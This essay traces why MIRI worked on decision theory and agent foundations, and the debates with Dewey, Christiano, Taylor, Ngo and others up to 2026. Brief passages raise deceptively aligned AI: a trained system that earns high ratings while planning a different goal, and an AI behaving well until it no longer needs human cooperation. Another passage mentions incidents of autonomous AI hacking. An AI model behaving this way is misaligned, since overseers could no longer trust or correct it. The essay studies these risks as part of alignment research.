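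MIRI's retro blackmail problem shows how an opponent could exploit the timing of an agent's self-modification. A blackmailer obtains an agent's original code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if confident, from studying the code, that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the blackmailer has the code but before the blackmailer decides. A causal reasoner treats the blackmailer's prediction as beyond its control, so it concludes that becoming an agent that refuses would not make the virus less likely and would cost an extra $50 million if the virus came. It therefore remains an agent that pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. An agent that treats the prediction as dependent on its own policy refuses to pay, so the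 blackmailer never releases the virus.

### Why humans were supposed to solve it first

Yudkowsky said in 2018 that decision theory has "multiple fixpoints", meaning that a self-improving agent can settle on different rules depending on where it starts. An agent that starts with causal decision theory does not switch to functional decision theory as it becomes more capable, just as greater capability would not correct a mistaken goal. If the mistakes that remain after self-improvement are dangerous, people have to give the AI a good enough rule at the start.

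Yudkowsky had earlier given a different reason for doing the work, which was that people who cannot solve such problems are not ready to build an AI that can. After proposing updateless decision theory in 2009, Dai wrote that an AI ought to be able to come up with these ideas itself. He thought finding the method by which people discover decision theories was perhaps more important, since an AI with that method would not be stuck with its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that the method is much harder to find than a theory. He suspected that anyone who understood even part of it could find timeless decision theory "as easily as falling backward off a tree", so he was extremely sceptical of people who claimed to have the method but were still confused by the puzzles. He added that he had once hoped to write an AI that would work out the correct theory of ethics while ethics was still a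 mystery to him, and that this had not worked. Beth, a character in his rocket dialogue, reasons the same way about the cannonball.

By 2012 Yudkowsky was applying the argument to philosophy in general. He objected to making an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its programmers could not answer. In his view, such questions are hard because nobody knows how to compute the answer, not because the computation would take too long. People who knew the procedure could probably carry it out themselves with little computing power. To illustrate, he asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time.

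MIRI also planned to build the AI itself. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". It planned to bring together people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there". A team with this plan, whose leader does not believe an AI can do its philosophy for it, has to treat decision theory as a prerequisite. The view of decision theory as a prerequisite fits Yudkowsky in 2012 and 2013, although he does not name decision theory in this part of the conversation.

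It does not fit Dai, who doubted in 2013 that a team like MIRI's could ever be confident enough in its ideas to treat them as final. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of induction had both looked very good at first but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. When another LessWrong user asked why he was going to a MIRI workshop despite these reservations, Dai answered that he was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

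The early Singularity Institute may also have liked decision theory because it seemed safe to work on openly. Its recruiting notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, lists decision theory among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

### Whether a self-improving AI could repair its own rule

In the mid-2020s, Tyre asked in *Eli's shortform feed*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, why MIRI had prioritized decision theory in its early years. One participant in the discussion dated that choice to fifteen years earlier. Tyre had seen Dai's recent account, in which MIRI feared a catastrophe if people built advanced AI before fully solving decision theory. The AI might give in to an acausal threat, which comes from an agent that cannot physically reach it but can predict how it would respond. It might do badly in a commitment race, where each side hurries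 to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Or it might fail to cooperate with other AIs.

Tyre found this surprising. The institute imagined a seed AI, a program that would improve itself until it was superintelligent, and expected many or all of its original parts to be flawed. Such an AI would examine its own reasoning and replace whatever worked badly. Tyre saw no reason why it could not notice, as the institute's researchers had, that its decision theory made it exploitable, and find a better one.

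Dai replied by collecting older statements, including Yudkowsky's remark about fixpoints. Another participant thought that decision theories are probably more like values than factual beliefs, so intelligent agents need not converge on one. A causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner would rewrite themselves into different agents. The participant suggested handling decision theories as one might handle values, by building AIs that avoid acting on a decision theory people might reject on reflection and that help people work out which one they endorse.

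A sceptic called this view extremely unlikely and suggested that greater intelligence would reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. The reply was that a causal reasoner would rewrite itself to cooperate only with copies that the rewrite can affect, which excludes any copy too far away for a signal to reach. The sceptic then granted that convergence is incomplete, but compared it to convergence among Bayesian reasoners, who come to agree on most things as evidence accumulates but can never come to believe a hypothesis to which they initially gave zero probability. He guessed that all actual minds would end up in the same class of decision theories, though he was not confident.

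Son of CDT therefore answers Tyre's question in principle, because an AI can improve itself by its own standards and still keep a rule its makers would not have chosen. How much that matters depends on how often the AI would meet agents whose copies or predictions of it were made before it rewrote itself. The most useful evidence on that is a 2018 Facebook discussion, which Dai also quoted.

Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else, began the discussion. He was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence using causal decision theory would be enough to save humanity. He wanted MIRI to move people from decision theory to naturalised induction, ontology identification and goals that refer to the outside world. He would have been surprised if anyone could align an AI without understanding those, so his doubts did not extend to agent foundations as a whole.

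Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He wanted the first advanced AI to carry out only a pivotal act, and he thought one could "plausibly get away with" causal decision theory in such a system if it met three conditions. It should think only about a bounded range of things that are near in space, time and probability. It should not be superintelligent in every field. It should also not be free to modify itself, so that the first two conditions continue to hold.

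His warning concerned more ambitious systems, and he illustrated it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player can predict the first and is known to refuse any offer below $9.99. A causal reasoner treats this policy as fixed and offers $9.99, because one cent is better than nothing. It also expects the policy to apply to any successor it builds, so it has no reason to build one that would hold out for more. Yudkowsky concluded that causal decision theory was unsuitable for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. But he added that nobody should attempt this with their first AI anyway.

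Others in the discussion doubted that the exploit would work. Linda Linsefors pointed out that a successor could hide where it came from. Cohen asked which agents would count as a causal reasoner's offspring, since almost any action it took would affect which agents existed later. Yudkowsky answered that son of CDT is a particular algorithm that causal reasoners would all tend to build. Cohen also argued that the first superintelligence would have to prevent the creation of any rival anyway to save humanity. That leaves only opponents outside its reach, such as an AI in a distant civilisation, and Yudkowsky's example does not show that the first AI would ever have to bargain with one.

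By 2018 Yudkowsky no longer treated the correct decision theory as something the first advanced AI had to contain. He still thought its builders ought to understand the theory, because that would tell them how to restrict a simpler system. As an analogy, he would have more trust in a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug than in one who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they could grasp. Understanding the theory would give builders a margin for error by showing them what they were giving up. Yudkowsky supports this claim with a rule of thumb about programming rather than a specific failure that the understanding would prevent.

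### Holes in the account of good reasoning

MIRI's later explanations also concern understanding. In *Comment on decision theory*, first written on social media in 2017 and posted in 2018, Bensinger denied that MIRI worked on decision theory to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He said MIRI worked on it because several connected puzzles expose gaps in what people know about good reasoning. He named counterfactuals, coordination and updatelessness (following the policy one would have chosen before learning certain facts).

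Bensinger drew an analogy with probability. With enough trial and error, someone who did not know probability theory could build a machine that reasons about probabilities, as evolution did when it produced humans. But the builder would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict from a particular design how safe or capable the system would be, or trace a fault to its root cause. He thought developers who did not understand counterfactual reasoning would be in much the same position, because a general AI constantly considers what would happen if it did one thing or another.

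Benson-Tilsen gives an example of such a fault that involves no copies or predictors. An agent believes that bees will attack it if it picks up a $10 bill, so it never picks up the bill and never learns that the belief is false. Trial-and-error learning usually avoids this trap by occasionally trying random actions, but an agent that experiments this way may do something catastrophic. Designers want an agent that neither gets stuck nor experiments dangerously, and Benson-Tilsen sees a direct conflict between the two requirements.

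Bensinger also quotes Soares, who gave his reason in mathematical form. Let Q be the set of actions an AI could take next, and let

f : Q → ℝ

assign each action a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes it. Building an AI then means finding an action q that makes f(q) large. Nobody can compute f exactly, so the AI has to estimate it, and this requires reasoning under logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to say which function f is, because "if the AI takes that action" can mean different things. In the copy dilemma, the causal reading gives f(cooperate) = 3p and f(defect) = 1 + 4p, and the functional reading gives 3 and 1. A perfect optimiser would choose opposite actions depending on which function it received.

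Soares's version comes closer than Bensinger's to making the theory necessary, because an optimiser cannot correct a badly chosen f by optimising it better. But the two functions recommend the same action in most everyday situations, where nobody is copying or predicting the agent. This fits Soares and Fallenstein's concession that causal reasoning might be good enough. From the agenda to this passage, Soares's position fits the reading that the research was for understanding, though he expected reliable systems to require that understanding.

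Bensinger went further in the 2019 discussion, writing that the main reason for the work "has never been" a fear that people would mistakenly build causal decision theory into an AI. He added that MIRI was fine with a system coming to reason correctly without being designed to, as long as its makers could still see the properties that bear on safety and the system turned out safe. This describes Bensinger's own view well, but it is too sweeping as history. Yudkowsky had used the faults of son of CDT a year earlier to argue against causal decision theory in an ambitious AI, and Dai remembered a similar fear as MIRI's original reason for the work.

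One participant in the exchange on Tyre's feed combined the two motives. He said MIRI was looking for an agent that is part of its environment and would endorse its own way of reasoning, and that both requirements came up in decision theory. Benson-Tilsen's list supports this. He calls it "crucial" that an agent have no incentive to change how it forms beliefs and chooses actions, because otherwise whatever people had proved about the agent might soon stop being true. He thinks making an agent that technically meets this requirement is not too hard, and that the interesting task is finding one whose rule people can also interpret.

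Benson-Tilsen nevertheless considered it plausible that people could build an aligned AI without a deeper theory of decisions. He mentioned Paul Christiano's approach as one alternative, in which AI systems extend human judgement and people can leave the more philosophical questions to that extended judgement. He still thought the theory "very worth pursuing" because it is a basic part of AI design and may take a long time to develop step by step. This amounts to pursuing the theory in case it is a prerequisite, and he suggested that people might first try to establish more definitely whether it is.

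### Dai's purposes

Dai wrote his own statement in July 2019, following Bensinger's example, and spoke only for himself. He thought decision theory research was useful for four things:

1. learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether people can make real progress on decision theory and how they do it;
2. understanding how AI could fail because of flawed decision procedures;
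3. making progress on related puzzles such as free will, logical uncertainty and anthropic reasoning (what to conclude from the fact that one exists as a particular observer);
4. putting human rationality on firmer foundations.

In his view, the research was not meant to supply a correct decision theory that programmers could use as the specification for a superintelligent AI, or to help anyone show that a given AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws.

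Dai excluded these because he did not expect humans to settle decision theory for good in the foreseeable future. Any theory they produce might have a flaw that other agents can exploit, for instance in how quickly or cleverly it makes commitments. Checking an AI for such flaws would require a definition of a flaw, which could itself be flawed, and no amount of searching could rule out that researchers had missed something. He therefore preferred to have a superintelligent AI work on philosophy until it had found and fixed the flaws, before it applied any one decision theory on a large scale.

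A reader objected that people cannot trust an AI to remove its own flaws if they cannot check it for flaws. Another thought the reasoning was circular, because people would need a safe AI to solve decision theory and would need decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai answered that it would be easier to understand what doing philosophy consists of, a subject he calls metaphilosophy, than to solve decision theory directly, just as someone who has to factor a very large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to try to factor it by hand. He also suspected that metaphilosophy tolerates more error. Humans do not already use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one if they kept improving it, but they may have a way of doing philosophy that would. His evidence for this difference is only suggestive.

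When asked whether other research would serve his purposes better, Dai said he had not compared the options before choosing decision theory. He compared them afterwards, and also started working directly on the nature of philosophy. He found decision theory more tractable than questions such as whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience, because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes real progress easier to recognise. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against him.

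His first, third and fourth purposes would be reasons to study decision theory even if AI were not dangerous, and the second makes the research useful for safety but not essential. From 2009 to the exchange with Tyre, he consistently wanted AI to be able to improve on human decision theories. If he considered anything a prerequisite, it was getting AI to do philosophy well. He wrote on Tyre's feed that bad philosophy by an AI was a serious risk. He worried less that it would choose causal decision theory than that it would make subtler mistakes, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains a reason to commit to accepting only a favourable deal.

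### Objections from philosophers and from practice

Academic philosophers have mostly not adopted MIRI's theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a blog post by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. It reports that he recommended major revisions and that the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained after an earlier round. He also thinks the theory is wrong. His verdict is evidence against functional decision theory as an answer to the puzzles, but it does not show that the puzzles were a poor way to find gaps in existing theories.

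A participant in the 2019 discussion argued that MIRI and the philosophers were asking different questions, since philosophers usually want to know what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers want to know which decision procedure to build into a machine. A causal decision theorist, who thinks the rational act is the one with the best effects, can consistently build a machine that does not reason causally if that machine would have the best effects. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor shows the player two open boxes. One holds a small sum, and the predictor has put a large sum in the other only if it expected the player to leave the small sum behind. Causal theorists would take both boxes, but if they were designing an AI that might face this choice, they too would want it to leave the small sum, so the philosophical dispute would make little difference to what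 anyone builds.

Bensinger replied by pointing to "son of CDT", the successor that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would design. A designer who reasons causally will, like the program on Monday, ignore copies and predictions that date from before the design. The philosophical dispute therefore affects which AI people should build, but only in this limited set of cases.

Bensinger also answered Christiano, who thought much of the disagreement was verbal. Christiano thought most causal decision theorists would agree that they should stop doing what they call the right thing if they could make themselves stop. Bensinger replied that showing a dispute to be verbal is a typical result of analytic philosophy. He added that if someone invented a way to copy human minds tomorrow, people who followed causal decision theory's advice to defect against their copies would be visibly worse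 off.

His reply assumes that the better decision theory is the one whose followers do better. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work in AI safety, think this standard is incomplete because rational choice also needs principles that do not depend on results. Followers of any decision theory can do badly in some situation. For example, a predictor could punish everyone who cooperates with copies of themselves. Comparing theories by their results therefore requires first deciding which situations count and how likely they are. Benson-Tilsen partly addresses this by requiring the best results only in "fair" problems, where success depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides.

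Another objection is that no real system will work by evaluating a formula for every action. *Indirect decision theory*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas, considers such a design unlikely even for superintelligent systems, which may have to think about how to think. It still finds it plausible that decision theory would help people understand how a mixture of heuristics and goal-directed parts comes to pursue a goal as a whole. Benson-Tilsen gives an example that applies to AI trained by trial and error, in which some actions crash the computer and interrupt the training. The crash also stops the process that would have penalized those actions, so the worst outcomes are missing from the system's experience. Standard theory overlooks this problem because it treats the agent as separate from the machine that runs it. An engineer could also notice the problem by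 reading the crash reports, without any theory.

The participants in Tyre's thread disagreed about how much theory such cases call for. One wrote that decision theory comes up in nearly all his conversations about technical AI safety or AI strategy. He thought that without it he would make bad predictions about what AIs do when many copies of them try to coordinate. Someone answered that this was a reason to understand the basic points, not to develop more advanced theories for extreme cases. The first participant replied that intelligent people still disagree about the supposedly basic points, and that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones. But he did not think decision theory was worth much more of his own time, because he doubted that more thought would produce a quick breakthrough. In MIRI's position fifteen years earlier, he would probably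 have invested quite a bit in it in case the problem turned out to be fairly straightforward, which so far it has not.

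## Whether alignment could be achieved without this research

Working on a theory in case it is needed makes most sense if nothing else could take its place. MIRI's leaders acknowledged that someone might find an approach that made highly reliable agent design (HRAD) unnecessary, but they knew of none. Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, gave the fullest reply in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017).

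### MIRI's case as Dewey understood it

Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD. The detailed versions neither convinced them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
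3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers who lack such a description will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

The argument includes no specific failure that work on any of HRAD's topics would prevent. It relies on the idea that understanding is valuable when problems are hard to foresee. Dewey took it seriously because basic science that began with confusion has often proved useful in ways nobody could have predicted, as with the work of Einstein and Turing. He also agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they can describe what it is doing in a way that makes them confident in it.

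He disagreed about where that description would come from. Step 2 assumes that it has to come from a general theory of reasoning and choice. The conclusion would not follow if an account of how developers trained a particular system could justify the same confidence.

### How his estimates combine

Dewey gave HRAD about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. Taking into account that few AI researchers supported the work, he put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20%, assuming that it reached maturity and that people did little other alignment research. Allowing for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. He was also about 75% confident that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and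 expected some of his analysis to prove mistaken.

Dewey did not show a calculation, but his figures fit together as

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10,

where 0.8 is the chance that HRAD would help a lot if it applied at all, and 0.5 is the chance that it would still help after other research had done what it could. The 75% does not enter as a simple factor. If learning from humans had a 75% chance of making HRAD superfluous, independently of everything else, the result would be 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dewey's 10% is twice that. The higher figure makes sense if HRAD is most likely to be useful in the situations where learning from humans goes badly.

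Someone who thinks nothing can replace HRAD would change the 0.5 to 1, which gives 20%. Most of Dewey's doubt was therefore about whether the theory would apply to real systems, rather than about substitutes. His estimate also assumes a mature theory exists. If there is only an even chance of getting one in time, the 10% becomes 5%.

His main reason for the 25% was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for some part of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest thing to a finished product of HRAD, and the most he could report was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He also thought that practical approximations to the axioms might require too much computation, or lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. The concepts might also not fit real systems.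 One may be able to describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it fails.

Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. Dewey suggested a test that would not require waiting for advanced AI. HRAD researchers could try to use their theory of logical uncertainty to show how a game-playing program such as AlphaGo might fail, though nobody in the discussion produced an example.

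A reader pointed out that a theory can be useful without describing a whole system. When several programs change the same data at the same time, they can overwrite one another's work or wait for one another forever. Temporal logic lets engineers state exact requirements, such as that any program that asks for a resource eventually gets it, and check a design against them. It doesn't cover memory use or the user interface. HRAD might likewise supply exact requirements for one part of an AI. This goal is more modest than the complete description Dewey was assessing and avoids some of his objections, but it still depends on the AI having a part that the requirements fit.

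### The review of five papers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's HRAD papers, and consulted its own technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI relative to other technical work with the same aim. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

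Dewey doubted that the reviewers had simply failed to understand an unfamiliar style of work by people outside the universities. Their summaries were mostly accurate, and some found a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar novel and impressive. Academic researchers had also taken up other topics from the same institute. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on value specification and on keeping AI systems open to correction, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

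Dewey acknowledged, though, that a lack of supporters can be misleading. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he attributed its small number of advocates among professional philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not apply this explanation to HRAD as a whole, because he knew of no AI researchers who had been convinced by HRAD after examining it as seriously as a few philosophers had examined the decision theory.

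Readers also objected that the four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) all had a background in machine learning or favoured using it to align AI, and so may have shared a blind spot. Christiano is a partial exception, since he had written agent-foundations papers before he changed direction. The review is good evidence that MIRI had not persuaded competent outsiders, but weaker evidence about whether the research would eventually matter.

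### Learning to reason from people

Dewey's favoured alternative was to train a system so that the steps of its reasoning match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. It could pick up human rules of thumb and sanity checks along with the parts of good reasoning that people know how to formalise. Designers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

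Christiano thought that an AI could be aligned without learning human judgement perfectly. In his view, even a very vague understanding of people is enough for it to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If it has roughly the right idea of what they want, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and this will lead it to correct its remaining errors. He described a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right behaviour, and developers only have to land somewhere inside it.

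Christiano's claim is about whether a system's errors shrink or grow as it is corrected. As an invented example, suppose a system's picture of what humans want starts with an error of 0.2, and each round of correction multiplies the error by k. After eight rounds, the error is below 0.001 if k is 0.5 and above 0.4 if k is 1.1. Christiano's crater is the region where k is less than 1. Anyone who believes this region exists has a reason to reject the near-zero odds that Beth, in Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, gives to plans nobody fully understands.

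Christiano himself saw two main ways for supervision to fail. The supervisors, who may be AI systems themselves, could misjudge decisions too complex for them. Training could also produce a deceptive system that appears to be inside the crater but is outside it, earning high ratings only so that it can pursue a different goal later.

Wei Dai thought it was too early to call Christiano's approach more promising than HRAD, because Christiano's ideas had received perhaps a tenth of the public discussion that MIRI's had, and their flaws might still be hidden. Dai also asked what would happen when an overseer disapproved of a powerful but dangerous technique, since a developer who gave it up might lose to a competitor who kept it.

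Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code for them, and that many of their problems would reappear in MIRI's approach. A logical inductor, for instance, pools the bets of programs that nobody has inspected, and it can generalise badly for much the same reasons as a trained network. He concluded that researchers should focus more on problems common to both approaches and less on decision theory or logical uncertainty. He also claimed that solving agent foundations would yield a way to break hard tasks into safe steps, which his own plan required, but that finding such a way would not solve agent foundations. Dai could not see why this would be so. If Christiano was right, solving agent foundations would be enough to meet that requirement but would not be necessary.

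Dewey allowed that parts of HRAD might be prerequisites. Learning from people might be reliable only if someone first solved logical uncertainty, or found a starting set of beliefs that other intelligent agents could not exploit. He thought this unlikely, but it was one of his reasons for going no higher than 75%. He was also willing to fund some HRAD work, partly because hardly anyone else would do it if MIRI did not, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the approach could apply.

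### Soares's replies

Soares called Dewey's reconstruction a decent summary but changed its third step. He claimed that some early choices that look small later make a system extremely hard to align, not that every small mistake leads to catastrophe. He compared these choices to a design decision in the C programming language in the early 1970s.

C stores the word "cat" as three letters followed by a zero, and a program finds the end of the word by reading until it reaches the zero. The designers could have stored the length, 3, in front of the letters instead. If the zero is missing, a program reads on into unrelated memory. A program that copies text without checking its length can also overwrite memory beyond the space reserved for the copy. Attackers still exploit such errors decades later.

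The comparison shows that a small early choice can be expensive to reverse. It is weaker evidence that designers need a theory of ideal reasoning, because the programmers already understood both methods and chose poorly between them.

Soares also denied that he was asking for bug-free software or a proof of safety. He thought an AI system with a seriously flawed design would most likely not work. Another likely result was a system so plainly misaligned that nobody would want to use it. If a careful project failed, he expected that the team either could not build AGI or could easily tell that its system was misaligned but could not work out how to align it in any reasonable time.

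On this account, theory mainly helps a team get unstuck. Soares thought that methods for directing a system's thinking at the right problem would be particularly hard to improvise late in development, and that designers with an incomplete theory would have to guess. But he also granted, in favour of the experimental approach, that if developers can usually see that a system is misaligned, they can learn from their failures, provided they have time.

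Dewey then asked for one or two foreseeable failures that some HRAD topic would address. Soares had written that MIRI often thought about such failures, whereas Dewey had understood HRAD to be about something more general. Soares listed several dangers but, as with logical uncertainty, did not match them to topics. He expected a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, to help people understand the first AGI systems in general, and so to help with deception, extreme solutions and unstable goals. For this to work, the theory must help people understand real systems, and that understanding must help them find a remedy. Dewey's 25% applied to the first step, and Soares's answer gave him no new reason to raise that figure.

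How much time developers get for trial and error depends partly on how fast AI improves. One reader thought HRAD was more promising if AI capability jumped suddenly, because people might have only one chance to get the basics right. With gradual progress, they could test each system and fix problems as they appeared. Another reader objected that even slow progress might not produce warnings, since an AI that depends on human cooperation has a strong reason to behave well until it no longer needs that cooperation. A third answered that an AI with many rivals can't count on being the first to gain enough power to do without humans, so it might act early and reveal its intentions.

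### Reasoning that the designers do not understand

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave a more exact reason to think that ordinary methods would leave a gap. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers by default do not understand. AlphaGo's top level is a search through possible moves, practice games against itself, and gradient descent. Its subsystem reasoning happens inside the network that suggests moves, and might include predicting their consequences.

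Taylor's version of MIRI's main concern is about consequentialist reasoning, meaning the choice of actions by predicting their results:

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in a subsystem.
4. A subsystem of this kind will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
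5. The first systems capable of a pivotal act will therefore cause a catastrophe.

HRAD was meant to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put at the top level of an AI system, where they could see it. They would still have to give the system the right goal, so HRAD would not solve alignment by itself.

Taylor described three other options. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, though this might be much less effective. They could hope that the system's top level stays in control, as it does in AlphaGo, whose search handles some logical uncertainty without a general theory. Or they could learn to align a system whose reasoning happens in a subsystem, which was the aim of Christiano's programme. Her argument makes HRAD a prerequisite only if all three fail. She also conceded that the case for studying decision theory and similar topics to find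 the core of good reasoning rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

Soares agreed with most of her account and said he would have been less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build highly capable systems. One critic accepted that subsystems would become more intelligent than the top level, but expected this to happen because the subsystems would be better at improving algorithms quickly. The result would be a pile of hacks with no simple complete description, and HRAD researchers would then be looking for a core that the systems people build do not contain.

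### Whether reasoning has a precise theory

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the belief in such a core "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact statements about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, so nobody can write down a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Realists about rationality think that intelligence resembles momentum. Ngo thought then that it was more like fitness, and he traced much of his scepticism about agent foundations to this disagreement.

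Defenders of the theory answered that fitness has good mathematics too. If a proportion p of a population carries a variant that gives them a fraction s more offspring than the rest, then in the simplest model the proportion in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

With p = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the variant rises to about 10.4% in one generation. The equation is exact and explains how small advantages spread, but it gives no way to find s by examining an animal. A theory of rational agents might likewise show what follows from an agent's beliefs and goals, but not how to find them in a neural network. That would still count as understanding, but developers would need another method to connect it to their systems.

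Another participant in the debate used the history of matrix multiplication to argue that better algorithms need not be simpler. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, and each is more complicated than the one before. However, all of them compute the same product, which can be defined in one line. MIRI was looking for a similar definition, an exact statement of what good reasoning achieves, as Shannon's ideal chess player is for chess. The two sides could not settle whether reasoning in general has such a definition.

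Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that even a fairly good theory might not be applicable to real systems. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* reports that he expected MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. In his view, imprecise theories fail when applied two steps away from their subject, and machine learning stands between HRAD and AGI. One critic who wanted better concepts of intelligence thought the research should use more cognitive science and less logic and mathematics.

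Abram Demski of MIRI denied that the dispute depended on realism, and said that becoming a thorough anti-realist would hardly change his view of the research. Shah had suggested that MIRI must be unusually confident that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will let them build AI they understand better, and that they can do it in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second and rejected the third. Demski answered that his view had something in common with all three, but was closest to another of Shah's suggestions, that present methods are so likely to end in disaster that even an unlikely route is worth taking.

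Dewey's low estimate for HRAD does not refute Demski, because a 10% or 20% chance is worth pursuing when every alternative looks worse. Demski's case depends on the claim that aligning systems built by machine learning is close to hopeless, which denies M in Rice and Manheim's formula. Evidence about trained systems is therefore more relevant to his reasons than further argument about whether reasoning resembles momentum.

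Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticised in 2018, and thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Forecasts and results by 2026

The evidence about what kind of AI would come first has gone against MIRI. Christiano had argued that people might build "prosaic AGI", which would reveal no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo considers Christiano vindicated, since developers are much closer to AGI and have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. By Dewey's reasoning, this also counts against HRAD, because a large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent.

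Taylor's second and third steps have held up well. Developers of language models understand the training procedure but very little of the reasoning it produces. Her fourth step, that such reasoning comes with a more or less random goal, is harder to judge. Language models learn first from human writing and then from human ratings, so their behaviour is far from random. Researchers still disagree about whether stable goals underlie that behaviour, and what those goals would be in a much more capable system.

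Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the standard way to make language models do what people ask. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the network to produce more of the kind they prefer. In an early result recounted by Ngo, raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters (175 billion against 1.3 billion). The effect is large, but it measures how much raters like the answers and provides little evidence about what a system does when its actions are too complex for them to judge.

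Human feedback is also only a partial test of Dewey's proposal. He wanted people to approve the steps of a system's reasoning, rather than let a network work out for itself how to make decisions while it learns to score well. Rating finished answers is a method of the second kind. Ngo complains that Christiano's theoretical schemes for supervising more capable systems had little influence on the engineering done in their name. The success of human feedback supports the idea that imperfect imitation can land inside the crater, but nobody has built the system Dewey thought would be safest.

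*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of how they should behave. If errors grew with capability as MIRI feared, we would expect more capable models to be less aligned. But the post also finds that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and that developers have not fully solved adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model well behaved when someone tries to make it misbehave. The post's graphs are sketches of the writer's intuitions.

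Measures of this kind are also open to the objection in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A senior alignment researcher at an AI company told Ngo that the best way to follow the company's progress on alignment was to use its model and see how aligned it was. The 2014 objection would apply to that advice.

Incidents of autonomous hacking by AI systems are evidence that training has not made such systems dependable, but not that a theory of logical uncertainty would have. When a participant in a discussion of Ngo's history claimed that technical safety had become surprisingly good, Ngo cited these incidents and called the claim bizarre. The participant agreed that they indicate a problem with present AI systems, and probably also with the culture of some of the companies.

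A defender of the experimental approach can reply that Dewey predicted failures of this sort. He expected that if a lack of basic understanding exposed people to unforeseen problems, some of those problems would appear before AI became powerful enough to be catastrophic, and researchers would then notice whether HRAD could help.

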